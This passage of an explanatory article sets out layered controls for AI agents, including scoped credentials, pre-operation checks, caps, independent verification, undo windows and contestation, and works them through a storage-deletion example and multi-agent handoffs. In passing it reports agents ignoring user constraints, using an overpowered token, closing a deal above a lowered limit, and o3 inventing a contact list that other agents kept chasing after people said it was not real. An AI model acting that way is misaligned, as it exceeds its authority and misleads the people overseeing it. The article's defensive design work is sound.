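| Recovery | How can someone repair the effect? | 2 |
| Contestation | How can an affected person obtain a review? | 1 |

The counts for permission and action come from the paper's two closest categories, authority boundaries and access to tools. Under the paper's strict standard, retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, and asking the same model a second time didn't automatically count as independent validation. Most sources described checkpoints, validation and recovery at least partially, but only 29 did so for contestation. Partial descriptions often included a promise of human review but no indication of when it would happen.

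These numbers don't show that products lack the controls. One person coded the sources, which were chosen for their technical detail, and someone writing a research paper about a coding agent has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. The 17 other sources showed a similar pattern, but that is a small group. Shi and DiFranzo make no claim about undisclosed controls, and they didn't test whether any control works.

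The stages are more useful for finding where a particular system fails. Suppose a coding agent edits a project with a complete log and a checkpoint, and a developer reviews the changes before merging them. If the agent's tests have already sent data to an outside service, the developer's approval comes too late to prevent it. Similarly, version control can't recall a release that other people have copied, even though it can restore a file.

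Contestation has no counterpart among the five controls. If an agent cancels a booking for two travellers, the one who never used the agent may not know it exists, let alone have access to its log. Thirty of the sources clearly described effects on third parties, but they seldom gave those people a way to object. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each consequential action a reference number that an affected person can quote, and naming whoever will review the complaint.

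### The storage task in a combined system

The controls act at different moments, so a company can combine them. Suppose the company with 600 datasets, each in three copies, again asks an agent to save $2,500 a month by deleting 500 copies. The head of storage is named as the person responsible and has the authority to stop the work and restore data.

She first agrees on the outcome, using the earlier clauses on cost, two verified copies and unlisted items. She adds that one of the two copies must open within a minute, so analysts don't have to depend on the slow archive.

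These clauses determine the agent's authority. It first gets a read-only credential to take an inventory and propose 500 deletions. A program calculates what would remain after the deletions, and the head of storage approves the list. The agent then gets a second credential, which works only on those 500 copies and expires when the job ends. The agent can't permanently erase deleted copies or change the backup settings. All of these limits are enforced outside the model, so context compaction can't remove them. Huang complained that neither Replit nor OpenClaw treated the user's constraint as durable.

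A shared record of effects lists the verified copies of each dataset and the deletions so far. The storage service writes the record, so it includes deletions that employees make by hand, and the agent can't edit it.

Before each deletion, the service checks that the copy is on the list and that two verified copies will remain, one of them quick to open. It checks and deletes in one indivisible step. Because the service applies the two-copy rule to every credential, the agent couldn't avoid it by finding a more powerful token in an unrelated file.

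Suppose the list includes copy C of a sales dataset, but copy B has become corrupt since the inventory. Deleting C would leave only one good copy, so the service refuses. Deleting B would save the same amount and leave A and C, but the agent has no authority over B. It proposes deleting B instead, and the head of storage approves that one deletion.

A company also has to decide which failures need a person's attention. *SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents, sorts constraints into hard, soft and escalation types, and a constraint's type determines where the system evaluates it. In this task, the two-copy clause would be hard, and a corrupt copy would call for escalation. The paper presents its design as compatible with the path policies of Kaptein and colleagues, which could supply the rule that runs at each evaluation point.

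The cap is 500 deletions, with a pause after the first 30. During the pause, a program running under a separate account opens the remaining copies of those 30 datasets and compares them with checksums recorded before the work began. At the end it repeats the check for all 600 datasets and also checks the settings and scheduled jobs. It doesn't rely on the agent's inventory or report.

Deleted copies stay recoverable for 30 days, and each dataset's owner receives a notice with a reference number. On day 12, a company lawyer discovers that a client's contract requires an archive copy. No clause in the specification mentioned the contract, so the deletion passed every check. She quotes the reference number, and the head of storage restores the copy. The undo window and the right to object cover some of what the specification left out, if somebody notices in time.

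### Which parts exist

| Part | Available now | Proposed, or tested only in prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed outcome | Coding tools that ask users to approve a specification first | Enforceable specifications for ordinary business tasks |
| Authority derived from the outcome | Short-lived credentials with a limited scope | Delegation Capability Tokens |
| Shared record of effects | Logs of a single agent's session | An up-to-date record covering many agents |
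| Check before each operation | Permission rules and automated reviewers | Monitors that track where each file's contents came from |
| Cap | Limits on spending and transfers | One budget for different kinds of harm |
| Independent check of the result | Automated software tests | Protocols that require agreed evidence before accepting a task as complete |
| Undo window | Soft deletes and snapshots | Dependable reversal across several companies' services |
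| Named person responsible | Assigned roles, and identity systems that link an agent to its owner | The same link between organizations that don't know each other |

Railway has adopted these parts unevenly. It now delays deletions for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab describes a connection service for agents that uses short-lived tokens with limited consent instead of long-lived tokens stored on disk. But when a customer asked about further protection after the PocketOS deletion (sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*), one person who replied still wished for API keys with a restricted scope. None of the products described so far combines all eight parts, so there is no direct evidence of how well they would work together.

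### When several agents share the task

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much common control the agents are under. One organization may govern all of them, several organizations may follow shared rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority.

Passing work between agents creates new errors even within one company. In one of the report's examples, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as ordinary text, without a departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with an empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

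Reid and colleagues recommend such forms for every handoff. They also recommend that an agent pass on less authority than it holds, and that the system recheck that authority at each sensitive action. Stopping the lead agent should stop every agent it started, and a time limit should end any that miss the signal. In the storage task, the inventory agent and the deletion agent would also need to share one cap and one record.

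A shared record can spread mistakes as well as prevent them. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The storage company's record should therefore separate the storage service's measurements from agents' reports.

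Suppose next that another firm runs the archive with its own agent. The storage company can't inspect that agent, and each firm's log covers only its own systems. Reid and colleagues propose shared identities and signed records so that investigators can join the two logs. A signature commits the archive firm to what it recorded, but it doesn't prove that the archive copy exists. The storage company should still retrieve and read that copy before deleting another copy.

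Neither firm can reverse a completed transaction on its own. In the report's example, a company authorizes a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Checking again when it committed to the deal would have prevented this. Without that check, a clearance period before the deal becomes final would give someone time to cancel.

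Responsibility is also harder to assign when several agents contribute to a loss. Reid and colleagues advise organizations to assign it to particular roles in advance, because investigators may never find one decisive action.

They advise treating any unknown agent on the open internet as potentially hostile. A company can restrict what its own agent can do, or deal only with agents that follow voluntary identity standards. The second option is still weak, since no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents and no operator can halt a failure across every platform. The storage company's safest course is to give no deletion rights to an agent that reads messages from strangers.

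The report selects controls from existing research and doesn't test them as a set. It also found, in conversations with companies in mid-2026, that few deliberately connect agents across business functions. Many of its claims about agents from different organizations therefore rest on simulations and comparisons with human markets.

### What the combined system costs

An unchecked agent could delete 500 copies in minutes, but the combined system first has to read the two remaining copies of each dataset. If each copy holds one terabyte and the storage reads 500 megabytes a second, reading one copy takes about 33 minutes. Reading all 1,000 would take 23 days one after another, or a little over a day with twenty running at once. The company could skip these reads by relying on last month's checks, but it would miss any corruption since then.

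False alarms add further delay. A fixed rule about the number of copies should rarely be wrong if the record is accurate. A monitor with the 4.2% false-alarm rate that Hossain and colleagues found would wrongly interrupt the 500 deletions about 21 times, while one with the 0.4% rate in Anthropic's tests would do so about twice. Fixed rules therefore make sense wherever they can express the requirement, with models kept for the judgements that rules can't make.

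Somebody also has to record each dataset's owner, required speed and legal restrictions. If that takes five minutes per dataset, labeling 600 datasets takes 50 hours. At $60 an hour that costs $3,000, more than the first month's saving, although the labels will be useful for later tasks. None of this is worthwhile for someone clearing old screenshots off a laptop, who only needs a recycle bin. Shi and DiFranzo likewise say that their seven stages shouldn't become seven prompts for every action.

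The central record also needs protection. It shows where the company keeps its data and what its employees and agents have done with that data. An attacker who could change the record might mark missing copies as verified, and every later check would pass. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can also be used to watch workers, and they recommend limiting who can read each part and how long the company keeps it. If the record goes offline, the storage service has to refuse all deletions, even urgent ones, until the record is back.
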